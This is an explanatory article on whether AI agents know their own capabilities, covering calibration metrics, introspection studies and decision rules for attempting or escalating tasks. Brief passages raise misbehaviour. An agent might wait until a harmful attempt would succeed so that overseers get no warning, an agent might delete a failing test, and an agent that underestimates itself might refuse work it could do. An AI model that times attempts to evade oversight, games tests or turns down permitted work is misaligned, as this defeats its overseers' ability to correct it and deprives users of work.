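# Knowledge of one's own capabilities as a link between self-awareness and planning in AI

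## What knowledge of one's own capabilities is and how it could link self-awareness to planning

Capability self-knowledge is accurate information that an agent can use about which tasks it can do and how reliably. These agents are mostly large language models (neural networks that produce text and computer code) with access to tools, so that they can work on a task over many steps. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety are interested in capability self-knowledge because it may connect a system's self-awareness with its ability to plan, which people usually discuss separately.

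Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program that depends on an old library, a package of ready-made code, with a security flaw. The agent can patch the library by changing a few lines that someone else wrote, or it can rewrite the parts that the program needs. A working rewrite is worth 10 to the owner, a working patch is worth 6, and a failed attempt at either is worth nothing. If the agent succeeds at such patches 90% of the time, patching is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 on average, so the rewrite is the better plan only if the agent completes such rewrites more than 54% of the time. The agent can't determine whether it does just by reading the library more closely. Two agents with the same goal and the same facts about the program should choose differently if one completes 80% of such rewrites and the other 30%. An agent that badly misjudges its own success rate can pick the worse plan even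 if it reasons carefully about everything else.

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions or subgoals (intermediate results on the way to a final goal) by predicting where they lead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of PlaNet, an agent that generates many possible action sequences, predicts the result of each with a learned model of its environment, and estimates how good each result would be. PlaNet's actions are small motor commands, which it can always issue. But an agent can decide on a larger action, such as "rewrite the parser", and fail to complete it. A planner that works with steps of that size needs a success estimate for each step, which is the probability it assigns to completing it, as well as a prediction of what follows once the step is complete.

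### Identity, behaviour and success

The word "self-awareness" covers several kinds of knowledge, and a system can have one without the others.

Knowledge of which system one is belongs to situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, together with the ability to use that knowledge when acting. The term does not imply consciousness, and Ngo and colleagues stress that tests of behaviour can measure situational awareness. *Taken out of context* (2023) explains the difficult part with an analogy from philosophy, in which a man knows some facts about Brad Pitt but does not know that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model may have read a great deal about how developers train and test models of its type without applying any of it to itself. Current models have only part of this knowledge. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked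 recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt (background instructions that normally contain the answer). The models named the right family but did not know their tier or version.

Predicting how a model will behave is different from knowing what it can do. It includes predicting whether the model will give up a correct answer when a user objects, or break a company's rules to finish a job. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues use the term "behavioural self-awareness" for a model's ability to describe its own behaviours without seeing examples of them in the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an example from that work, in which a model trained on examples of insecure code can state that the code it writes is insecure.

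Knowledge of one's own capabilities also includes predicting whether one will succeed at a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this by asking models for the probability that they would solve a programming task and separately having them try it.

The coding agent could have either of the first two kinds of knowledge and still choose badly. Knowing its exact version number helps only if it has also read how that version performs on rewrites. It might correctly predict that it will choose the rewrite, begin with the tests and go through the parser function by function, yet be wrong about whether the result will run. An agent with a reliable record of its past rewrites could make the right choice without knowing its own name. A planner compares plans by what they are likely to achieve, so it uses the success estimate directly.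 Knowledge of identity and behaviour matters to this choice mostly because it can improve that estimate.

An agent can make the estimate before, during or after an attempt, but only an estimate made beforehand can keep it from starting a hopeless one. Advance estimates are hard to test on short tasks, because a model that can reason privately may simply solve the task and then report that it can. Barkan and colleagues switched off private reasoning for their short tasks. An agent facing a week of work cannot solve the whole task privately before making its estimate.

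It is also easy to mistake general knowledge for self-knowledge. A model may rate a task as hard because such tasks are hard for language models as a class. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) define individuated metacognition (metacognition is monitoring and regulating one's own thinking) as a model's ability to assess its own capabilities on particular questions, without exercising them, beyond what a signal shared across models explains. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, make the same distinction for behaviour. They ask a model what it would do and what "capable AI agents in general" would do, then check whether the first answer predicts the model's behaviour better. (The next section covers how models score on such tests.) A planner can use an accurate estimate whatever its source. A general sense of difficulty is accurate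 enough for an agent with typical strengths, but it will mislead an agent that is unusually good at parsers or unusually bad at network code.

Published scores should be interpreted with care for the same reason. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 14,381 test items, classifies confidence ratings as metacognition, judgements about whether the model can solve a problem as self-awareness, and planning itself as situational awareness. If situational awareness scores on this benchmark rose with planning, that would be partly because they already include planning.

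### Stated and unstated estimates

Explicit self-assessment is a judgment that an agent can state and use in its reasoning, such as "I have a 40% chance of finishing this rewrite." Implicit self-assessment shapes an agent's choices even though the agent cannot state it. Much of the evidence for the implicit kind comes from creatures that cannot report probabilities. *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* describes earlier experiments in which two- and three-year-olds and non-human primates declined risky choices or sought information they lacked. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) cites a study in which rats showed confidence in a decision by waiting longer for the food it might earn them. *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency* explains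 that researchers can use bets to study implicit self-assessment in human adults.

Researchers can also examine a language model's internal workings. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the probability it gives to its chosen answer serves as a measure of confidence. According to Steyvers and Peters, such measures consistently separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence that models state in words. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, beat stated confidence in all three domains of the study.

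A researcher's ability to extract a signal is only weak evidence that the model uses it, though. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing that models use such a signal. The researchers gave four models multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. Internal confidence and stated confidence each helped to predict when a model would decline, and when the researchers strengthened the internal confidence signal in one model, it declined less often. So at least in this narrow setting, some self-assessment affects choices, and stated confidence does not capture all of it.

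An unstated sense of doubt can be enough for an agent to turn down the task at hand, but comparing plans is harder without explicit estimates of its chances of success. For example, an agent that completes each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes a five-step plan 59% of the time and a two-step plan 81% of the time. Explicit estimates also let the agent warn its user that it may fail.

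### How to measure a success estimate

Success estimates can be judged separately on their calibration and discrimination. They are well calibrated if they match actual success rates, so that the model solves about 70% of the tasks it rates at 70%. They discriminate well if they are higher for tasks the model will solve than for tasks it will fail. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

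The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared gap between estimate and outcome,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the estimate for task $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better.

The table applies these measures to an invented agent that attempts six tasks and completes three. The "flat" column gives every task the agent's average success rate. The "by size" column rates small tasks high and large ones low, as general knowledge of programming would suggest. The "inflated" column reflects the agent's real strengths, but its numbers for the failed tasks are all too high.

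| Task | Outcome | Flat | By size | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a default setting | success | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Patch the date function | success | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Patch the network code | failure | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Port the tests to a new language version | failure | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Rewrite the parser | success | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Rewrite the whole library | failure | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
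| **Average estimate** (actual rate 0.50) | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The flat estimates are perfectly calibrated because the agent rates all six tasks at 50% and completes half of them. But they are useless for choosing among the tasks, since they give the parser and the whole library the same chance of success. The inflated estimates are badly calibrated but sort the tasks correctly, and they earn the same Brier score as the flat ones.

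A standard decomposition of the Brier score shows how that happens. The score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) apply this decomposition to language models in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. Reliability is the calibration error. Resolution is how far the success rates of differently rated groups of tasks spread around the average. Uncertainty depends only on the tasks, and is 0.25 when half of them succeed. The flat column comes to 0 − 0 + 0.25, and the inflated one to 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25.

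Real models produce something close to the flat column. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared the confidence that small Qwen2.5 models stated with two other signals, one of which was the agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error of the three but only half the resolution of sampled agreement, because it stayed near the models' average accuracy. Measuring calibration alone can't reveal this weakness. For example, one of the metacognition scores in AwarenessBench is one minus the calibration error, so the flat column would get a perfect score on it.

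The inflated column is also easier to repair than the flat one. Reading 0.90 as "yes" and 0.70 as "no" would make it perfect. Kumaran and colleagues use a milder correction, rescaling a model's confidence to match its accuracy. This leaves AUROC unchanged because the estimates stay in the same order. No rescaling can help the flat column, because its estimates are all the same. Still, an agent that acts on its raw estimates needs calibration too. If it attempts every task it rates above 0.60, the inflated estimates lead it to attempt all six, and it fails at three.

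Usage varies between authors. Moran and Whiting use "calibration" to mean whether confidence ranks outcomes correctly, which we called discrimination above.

### Why training might produce it

A passage on reinforcement learning by Ngo and colleagues is an influential source in AI safety for the hypothesis that self-knowledge and planning are linked. In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, which is usually a trained network. The agent receives a numerical reward for the results of its actions, and training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

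They argue that on many training tasks a policy has to choose between courses of action, and the best choice depends partly on what the policy can do, so it "would benefit from understanding its own capabilities". A policy that uses this knowledge gets more reward than one that does not, and training reinforces whatever led to the reward. They expect the same pressure to favour other self-related knowledge, such as which questions the policy can answer and how machine learning systems commonly fail.

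This argument about incentives gives a reason to expect capability self-knowledge in well-trained agents, but it doesn't show that they have it. The incentive also depends on the training tasks. If developers give the agent one task at a time, with only one workable approach and no penalty for failing, an accurate success estimate earns no extra reward. Even when the agent has a real choice, a simple habit may earn nearly as much as an estimate. For example, a coding agent that completes few rewrites during training could learn to always patch, and then have no estimate to guide it when its skills improve or the libraries change.

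Variengien gives a reason to doubt that the incentive has had much effect so far. Recent models have been trained on enormous numbers of difficult tasks, but their stated estimates of their own capabilities are poor. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves about the same score on an index of general capability. Variengien suspects that these estimates come more from text about older systems than from the models' own track records. These quick experiments tested only stated estimates, and they leave open whether training has produced implicit estimates that don't appear in the models' answers.

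### Three claims that can come apart

"Self-knowledge and planning are connected" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

The use claim is that an agent plans better when it accurately knows its own capabilities. Testing this means keeping the agent fixed and changing only what it knows about itself, for instance by giving it a table of its past success rates. The claim could be true even if training in self-assessment did nothing for planning skill, and even if each new generation of models planned better than the last without judging itself any better.

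According to the learning claim, training one of the two abilities improves the other. This may be true in only one direction. Practice at long tasks might improve a model's success estimates, while practice at estimating has no effect on its long tasks. The learning claim can also be true when the use claim is false. For example, learning to predict success might teach a model to spot the difficult part of a task, which improves its plans. The model might still ignore success estimates when it chooses, so giving it perfect estimates would change nothing. Nor do the two abilities need to rise together across models, since developers might rarely train either one in this way and other changes might drive progress.

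The timing claim is that self-awareness and planning improve together across successive AI models. More data and larger networks could produce that pattern even if the two abilities weren't linked, just as a child's height and vocabulary both grow with age. The pattern alone therefore cannot establish that agents use their self-knowledge to plan, or that training one ability would speed up the other.

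The order in which planning ability and knowledge of one's own capabilities develop matters for AI risk. An agent that becomes good at planning before it can judge its own chances of success may attempt harmful things and fail, and failed attempts give its overseers a warning. An agent that already judges its chances accurately could wait until an attempt would succeed, so the warning might never come.

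## How well language models predict their own behaviour and success

In 2025, language models were still too optimistic about their chances of success to judge well when to attempt a task. Barkan and colleagues asked models from three families (Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude) to estimate in advance their chances of solving 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They compared these estimates with the results of separate attempts. They also ranked the models within each family by average score on four standard benchmarks to see whether self-assessment improved with general capability.

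Every model overestimated its success rate. The overestimate shrank with each step up in capability among the Claude models but followed no trend among the others. The models were better at discriminating between tasks they would complete and tasks they would fail, and most did so better than chance. Only the Claude models improved at this with capability, though most of them had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

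For an agent choosing between plans, the overconfidence is probably the smaller problem, because rescaling can correct it but cannot improve weak discrimination.

Barkan and colleagues had no human programmers for comparison, because people's time on coding tasks is expensive. They cite work by Cash and colleagues on trivia questions and hand-drawn illustrations, in which models typically predicted their own accuracy at least as well as people did, with AUROC values similar to those on the Python tasks. People may therefore also be only modestly good at telling which tasks they will get right. The models also could not reason privately before giving their estimates. Reasoning may not have helped much, since when Barkan's team tested longer tasks with reasoning switched on, reasoning models judged their chances no better than other models did.

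A model may be able to tell more about itself than its stated probabilities show. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tests models without asking for probabilities, using a method adapted from research on animals. A model plays a game in which it can either answer a question or delegate it. If it has an internal sense of its confidence and can use it, it should delegate more of the questions it finds hard, which the researchers identify from an earlier test. A forum post on these experiments, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, gives results for eleven frontier models. Eight delegated better than chance on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, but only two did so on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions.

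The post calls this surprising, because people seem to find it easier to tell at a glance whether they remember a fact than whether they can work something out. But the two sets also differ in format. When a model is given four possible answers, a strong preference for one of them can serve as a cue that an open question doesn't provide. The eight successes may therefore be due more to the multiple-choice format than to the questions being about reasoning.

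### Chances at a task and general ability

In December 2026, Variengien found the opposite error. Recent frontier models underestimated their own capabilities when asked to guess their score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Variengien then gave the models free access to the web and to coding tools so that they could test themselves, but they barely changed their guesses. Most of the change that did occur came from models finding out how recent their training data were and concluding that they must have been released after that date. Hardly any came from how well they performed when they tested themselves.

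These results need not conflict with the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues measured, because a chance of success and a place on an index are different quantities. To estimate its chance at a Python task, a model reads the task and judges whether it could write that code. To guess its index score, it has to know how the scale works, where other models fall on it, and how it compares with them. A model might solve 70% of a set of tasks but rate its chance at 90% on each. Asked for its index score, the same model might give one it remembers from last year's models. It would then have overestimated its success rate and underestimated its general ability.

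Time is another possible explanation. The newest models in the Python experiment came from the generation of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a year older than Claude Fable 5.2. If the trend among Claude models continued, the latest ones may be less overconfident about single tasks as well. An index guess can't show whether they are, so someone would have to give them the Python tasks or harder ones.

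Estimates for individual tasks matter most for planning. An agent choosing between a patch and a rewrite gains little from knowing its index score, which is the same for both. The general estimate matters more when a task is unlike anything the agent has seen, because the agent then has little else to start from. An agent that mistakes itself for an older, weaker model might turn down work it could do or break a job into needlessly small steps.

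### Predicting behaviour

A plan can also depend on what the agent will do partway through, such as whether it will delete a test that keeps failing. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour. Most are counterfactual questions about what the model would do if someone changed its prompt. The researchers run the model several times on both the original and the edited prompt, and record whether its most common answer changes. Separately, they show the model both prompts and ask whether the edit would change its answer.

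Strong models can fail to predict their own behaviour even in simple cases. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school mathematics problem whose answer was 623. When researchers inserted a short misleading statement into the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine runs out of ten and Gemini did so in all ten. Both models had predicted that the edit would not change their answers.

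Another example suggests where such errors come from. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 how many hours two people need for a jigsaw puzzle, and told it to give a smaller number than it calculated. In all five runs, Opus ignored that instruction and correctly answered one hour. But when the researchers asked which part of the prompt had most influenced its answer, it picked the instruction. The request for hours in fact had the most influence. Without it, Opus usually answered 60, the number of minutes. Opus seems to have reasoned about how such an instruction would affect an obedient model, even though Opus had ignored it.

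Raw accuracy on these questions can mislead. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, it can score 95% by always predicting "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that knows only the model's overall tendencies, and call the difference "skill":

$$\text{skill} = \text{score of the model's predictions} - \text{score of the simple rule}.$$

A skill of zero means that the model's predictions contain nothing useful about the particular case. The best of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147. The scale nominally runs up to 1, but the highest achievable skill is lower. For example, where the simple rule scores 0.75, perfect predictions would give a skill of only 0.25. An average of 0.147 is therefore better than it looks, though still far from reliable prediction. General capability was a poor guide to skill. At predicting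 whether an edit would change their answer, some small and mid-sized models had more skill than several of the strongest.

One of the nine formats asks the model to estimate its chance of success, and a strong model could be far off there too. On a question about social stereotypes, the researchers showed Opus 4.7 the benchmark's reference answer and asked how likely it was to give the same answer. Opus put the chance at 60%. In all five runs, it instead declined to choose for lack of information, a possibility it had mentioned in its reasoning.

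Training improves such predictions. Zeng and colleagues built questions about model behaviour from roughly 100 public datasets and used them to train three open models with reinforcement learning. Average skill rose in all three. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar gain from training models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The gain carried over to a different test, which used prompts containing a hint, such as a suggested answer. When shown their own response, the trained models were much better than before at judging whether they would have answered differently without the hint.

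### Does a model know itself better than an outsider could?

Researchers separate a model's self-knowledge from its general knowledge of language models by testing whether it predicts its own behaviour better than an equally informed outsider does. Such an advantage is called privileged access.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict properties of its own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character it would write. They then trained another model on the same facts about the first. The first model still predicted its own responses better than the other model did, and they concluded that it had information about itself that the training facts did not contain.

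Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raised two objections. Models showed strong signs of this ability only after special training, so it might not arise on its own. The outside model also had different training data and tendencies, so it might have failed for reasons other than a lack of access. A nearly identical model would make a fairer comparison.

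They therefore tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. One of their two experiments used pairs of sentences that differ slightly, where one is grammatical and the other is not. A model's real preference between two sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ follows directly from the probabilities it assigns to them:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

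The researchers also asked each model in words which sentence was better English, or whether each one was acceptable, and computed a second preference, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, from the probabilities of its replies. If a model has privileged access, its replies should match its own $\Delta\text{Direct}$ more closely than that of a very similar model, but they did not. The more similar two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's probabilities, and a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. This is strong evidence against privileged access to linguistic knowledge in models not trained for it, but it doesn't refute the finding of Binder and colleagues about models that had been trained to predict their own behaviour.

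Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, make the standard more precise by taking computation into account. They define introspection as learning about one's internal states through a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a system without this advantage to a patient who correctly reports a fever after reading a thermometer, as anyone else in the room could have done.

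In one experiment, four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, was high or low. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence they nearly always said high, and when it asked for a factual one they said low, whatever the real setting was. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's.

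After training, Zeng and colleagues asked models to predict each other's behaviour as well as their own. A Qwen model predicted a less capable Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did. One pair of models did show an advantage in predicting their own behaviour, on questions about how often an edit would change an answer. Overall, being good at predicting language models seemed to matter at least as much as being the model in question.

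The definition of Song, Lederman and colleagues also shows why privileged access to behaviour may not help much with long plans. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that a model could pass the test of Binder and colleagues by simulating its own response and reading off the answer. This works for predicting the second character of a reply, but faithfully simulating a week of programming would take about as much computation as doing the work.

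Singh and colleagues also re-examine more direct claims that models can report on their internal states. In one earlier experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations (the numbers its network computes as it processes text), and the model learned from examples to predict which group a new sentence belonged to. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input alone, before the model had processed it, and the classifier predicted the groups at least as well as the model did. The groups reflected features of the sentences, so the model could have predicted them without access to its activations.

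*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the model's activations directly. Lindsey recorded the activation pattern that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in a Claude model. He then added that pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

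Even this result could have a simpler explanation, which is that the model notices only that something is odd. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no change to its activations, and four open models often reported an injection anyway. They could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used, because outsiders lack the necessary access. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models, called the results "fairly messy", and attributed much of the apparent introspection to other factors.

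The outcome of this debate matters less for planning than for the study of introspection, because detecting a foreign concept is very different from judging whether a rewrite will work. But if an agent has no privileged access to itself, it has no natural advantage in predicting its own success over a second model that has observed its behaviour. A developer who wants good success estimates could then train the second model instead of the agent.

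### What an estimate can rest on

A model estimating its chance of success at a task can draw on three kinds of evidence: text about AI systems, signals in its own network as it reads the task, and a record of how earlier attempts went.

Text is the weakest of these when capabilities change quickly, because most of it describes earlier models. That would explain the low self-ratings Variengien found. Unless developers correct the model's view of itself in later training or in the system prompt, it will lag behind the model's abilities.

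How a model describes itself also depends on factors unrelated to its abilities. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) studied the chat template, the standard formatting that separates a user's messages from the model's replies. Eight small open models produced more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" with the template, and more phrases such as "I feel" without it. In three of the models, Maczan found a direction in the activations that controls this. Adding it made a model produce disclaimers as if the template were there, and removing it made disclaimers rarer. These experiments tested phrasing, and a model's numerical estimates might be less sensitive to the template. Still, a researcher who gets a modest self-assessment from a chat model should check whether the template caused the modesty.

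Signals inside the network are more informative. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations after the models had read a mathematics or programming question but before they began to answer. The researchers had the models attempt each question, up to 50 times for the smaller models, and trained linear probes to predict success from the activations. (A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can only find information that they encode fairly directly.) On mathematics, the probe for one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reached an AUROC of 0.84 when the model gave a single answer, compared with 0.64 for a classifier given only the words of the question.

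The signal in the activations is partly specific to the model. On about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results, probes could estimate both how hard students found a problem and how often the model solved it. The estimates were more accurate for the students' difficulty, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, than for the model's success rate, with 0.40 to 0.64. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two orderings agree completely.) But the probe's estimate predicted whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, would fail better than the students' difficulty did, at every level of reasoning.

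The evidence is weaker on programming questions. The probe for one small coding model reached 0.91, but the classifier that used only the words reached 0.86, and for another model the words-only classifier did slightly better than the probe. Much of the information a probe finds on these questions may already be in the task description.

Longer reasoning also makes success harder to predict in advance. The table gives results for GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics questions. The model answered each question five times, and the majority answer counted. The non-linear probe is a small neural network, which can find patterns that a weighted sum misses.

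| Reasoning effort | Questions solved | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, non-linear probe | AUROC, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The model solved more questions as it reasoned longer, while the linear probe became worse at telling which ones. The non-linear probe recovered much of the loss at high effort, so some of the information was still there in a less accessible form. Part of the decline seems unavoidable to me in principle, since

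 the outcome of a long chain of reasoning depends on steps that the model has not yet taken when the probe reads its activations. An agent that works for days is further along the same path.

These results show that a model can hold information about its chances of success that it doesn't report. Lugoloobi and colleagues used a probe to read this information and send each question to a model that was likely to solve it. On one mathematics set, they matched the accuracy of their best model at up to 70% lower cost. But the model may not be able to state the same estimate, however it is asked. The probe learned how patterns of activity relate to success from hundreds or thousands of questions with known outcomes. The model produces these patterns but may never have learned what they mean for its chances.

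That kind of learning requires a record of past attempts. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, gave ten small open models such a record. They measured the probability each model gave to the correct option in multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They then trained a copy of each model, with a probe attached, to predict that probability before answering. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on question categories left out of the training.

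The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because the researchers read the first estimate from the model's words and the second from the probe. The trained copies also lost the ability to answer questions, so they could only make predictions about the original model. But the gain appeared in every model and on every dataset.

Yax and colleagues compared the trained estimates with a second quantity, output consistency, which measures how strongly a model concentrates on one answer:

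$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it always gives the same answer. It takes no account of whether the answer is right, as an invented question with four options shows:

| The model's answer probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
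|---|---|---|
| 97% on the correct option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0.00 |

On medical questions, the estimates of one trained model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The estimates were far too high for many questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

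The difference came from how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic test questions were much like those in training, while the medical test covered whole topics, such as ophthalmology, that the training had omitted. When the researchers gave science and medical questions to models trained on arithmetic, the estimates tracked consistency instead of accuracy. Estimates for individual questions also tracked consistency more closely the further the question was from the training data. The estimates began to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later, and they tracked accuracy only on questions close to the training data.

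Yax and colleagues compare a model's knowledge of its self-consistency to first-person knowledge, and its knowledge of its accuracy to third-person knowledge. A model can tell from its own state how settled its answer is, on any subject. But it can learn how often it is right about arithmetic only by seeing results, as an observer would, and those results reveal little about its accuracy in ophthalmology. Yax and colleagues add that people may be similar, citing research in which human confidence about perception followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

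The study covers small models that answer factual questions without reasoning, so it may not describe how a frontier agent judges a programming job. But the difficulty isn't limited to such models. If the coding agent wrongly believes that a function in the new library takes its arguments in the old order, it will write the same faulty call in every draft. Its internal signs of certainty will be the same as if the belief were true, so only an outcome, such as a failed test, can expose the mistake.

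Agents get such outcomes all the time, but they differ in how much they adjust their predictions in response. Variengien's models hardly revised their index guesses after testing themselves, whereas some of the models that Barkan and colleagues gave a series of paid tasks became less overconfident after failing a few.

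## Deciding whether to attempt a task

The simplest use of a success estimate is deciding whether to start a task at all. Suppose that success brings a gain $G$, failure costs a loss $L$, and declining brings nothing. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, an attempt is worth on average

$$pG - (1-p)L,$$

which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If the coding agent gains $G = 10$ from a working rewrite and loses $L = 5$ repairing a broken one, it should attempt any rewrite that has a better than one-in-three chance of working. If a broken rewrite would take down a payment system, making $L = 90$, the agent should attempt it only if the chance is above 90%. $G$ and $L$ must include every difference between attempting and declining, such as the time the agent could have spent on other work.

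An inaccurate estimate does harm only if it and the true chance of success fall on opposite sides of this cutoff. An agent that estimates a 90% chance as 60% still attempts the rewrite, where repairing a failure means a loss of 5, so its mistake does no harm. If it estimates a 25% chance as 40%, it makes an attempt it should have declined. The average loss from such a mistake is $G+L$ times the distance between the true chance and the cutoff, which here is 15 × 0.083, or 1.25. The agent is therefore most likely to misjudge tasks close to the cutoff, where the average loss is smallest.

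### Asking for help

An agent can often consult someone before deciding. Suppose an expert can review the planned rewrite and reliably tell the agent whether it would work, but asking lowers the agent's payoff by a fixed amount $c$. The agent then attempts the rewrite only if the expert says it would work, so asking has an expected value of $pG - c$. This is better than declining without asking when $p > c/G$, and better than an unaided attempt when $p < 1 - c/L$.

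| Success estimate | Best choice | If $G=10$, $L=5$, $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Below $c/G$ | Decline | Below 10% |
| Between $c/G$ and $1-c/L$ | Ask | 10% to 80% |
| Above $1-c/L$ | Attempt | Above 80% |

The middle zone shrinks as $c$, the amount deducted for getting help, increases. It disappears when $c$ reaches $GL/(G+L)$, or 3.33 in the example, and the agent returns to the single cutoff of one in three.

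The zones look different if the helper takes over the task. A helper who succeeds with probability $q$ makes asking worth $qG - (1-q)L - c$, whatever the agent's own chances are. As long as that is more than zero, declining is never the best choice, and the agent should hand over when

$$p < q - \frac{c}{G+L}.$$

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives an equivalent rule for a small model that can pass its work to a larger one. Shaikh also proves that the calibration error of the small model's estimate limits how much it can lose by handing over at the wrong time. The paper's conclusion is that better calibration helps more than a cleverer rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, study the case where the helper is a person who is always right. They point out that an agent whose estimates are all 20 points too high behaves as if it had lowered its cutoff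 by 20 points.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested how models decide whether to attempt a task. Eight models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then either acted on the prediction or passed the case to a person. Each model saw how accurate a simple statistical rule was on cases of that kind. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would pass half of its cases to a person. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and above 90% for four of the others. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

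Next, the researchers set the penalty for an error at four times the penalty for asking, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time before it was told the penalties. Telling it the penalties raised this only to 64%, and letting it reason made no difference, but doing both raised it to 79%. The researchers then trained the model to write out the penalty calculation, and it chose correctly almost every time, even on a dataset left out of the training. When they withheld the accuracy figures, the trained model made up its own and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

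That last comparison comes close to testing the use claim directly, because the agent stays the same and only its information about reliability changes. However, that information came from outside and described the statistical rule's accuracy, not the model's own.

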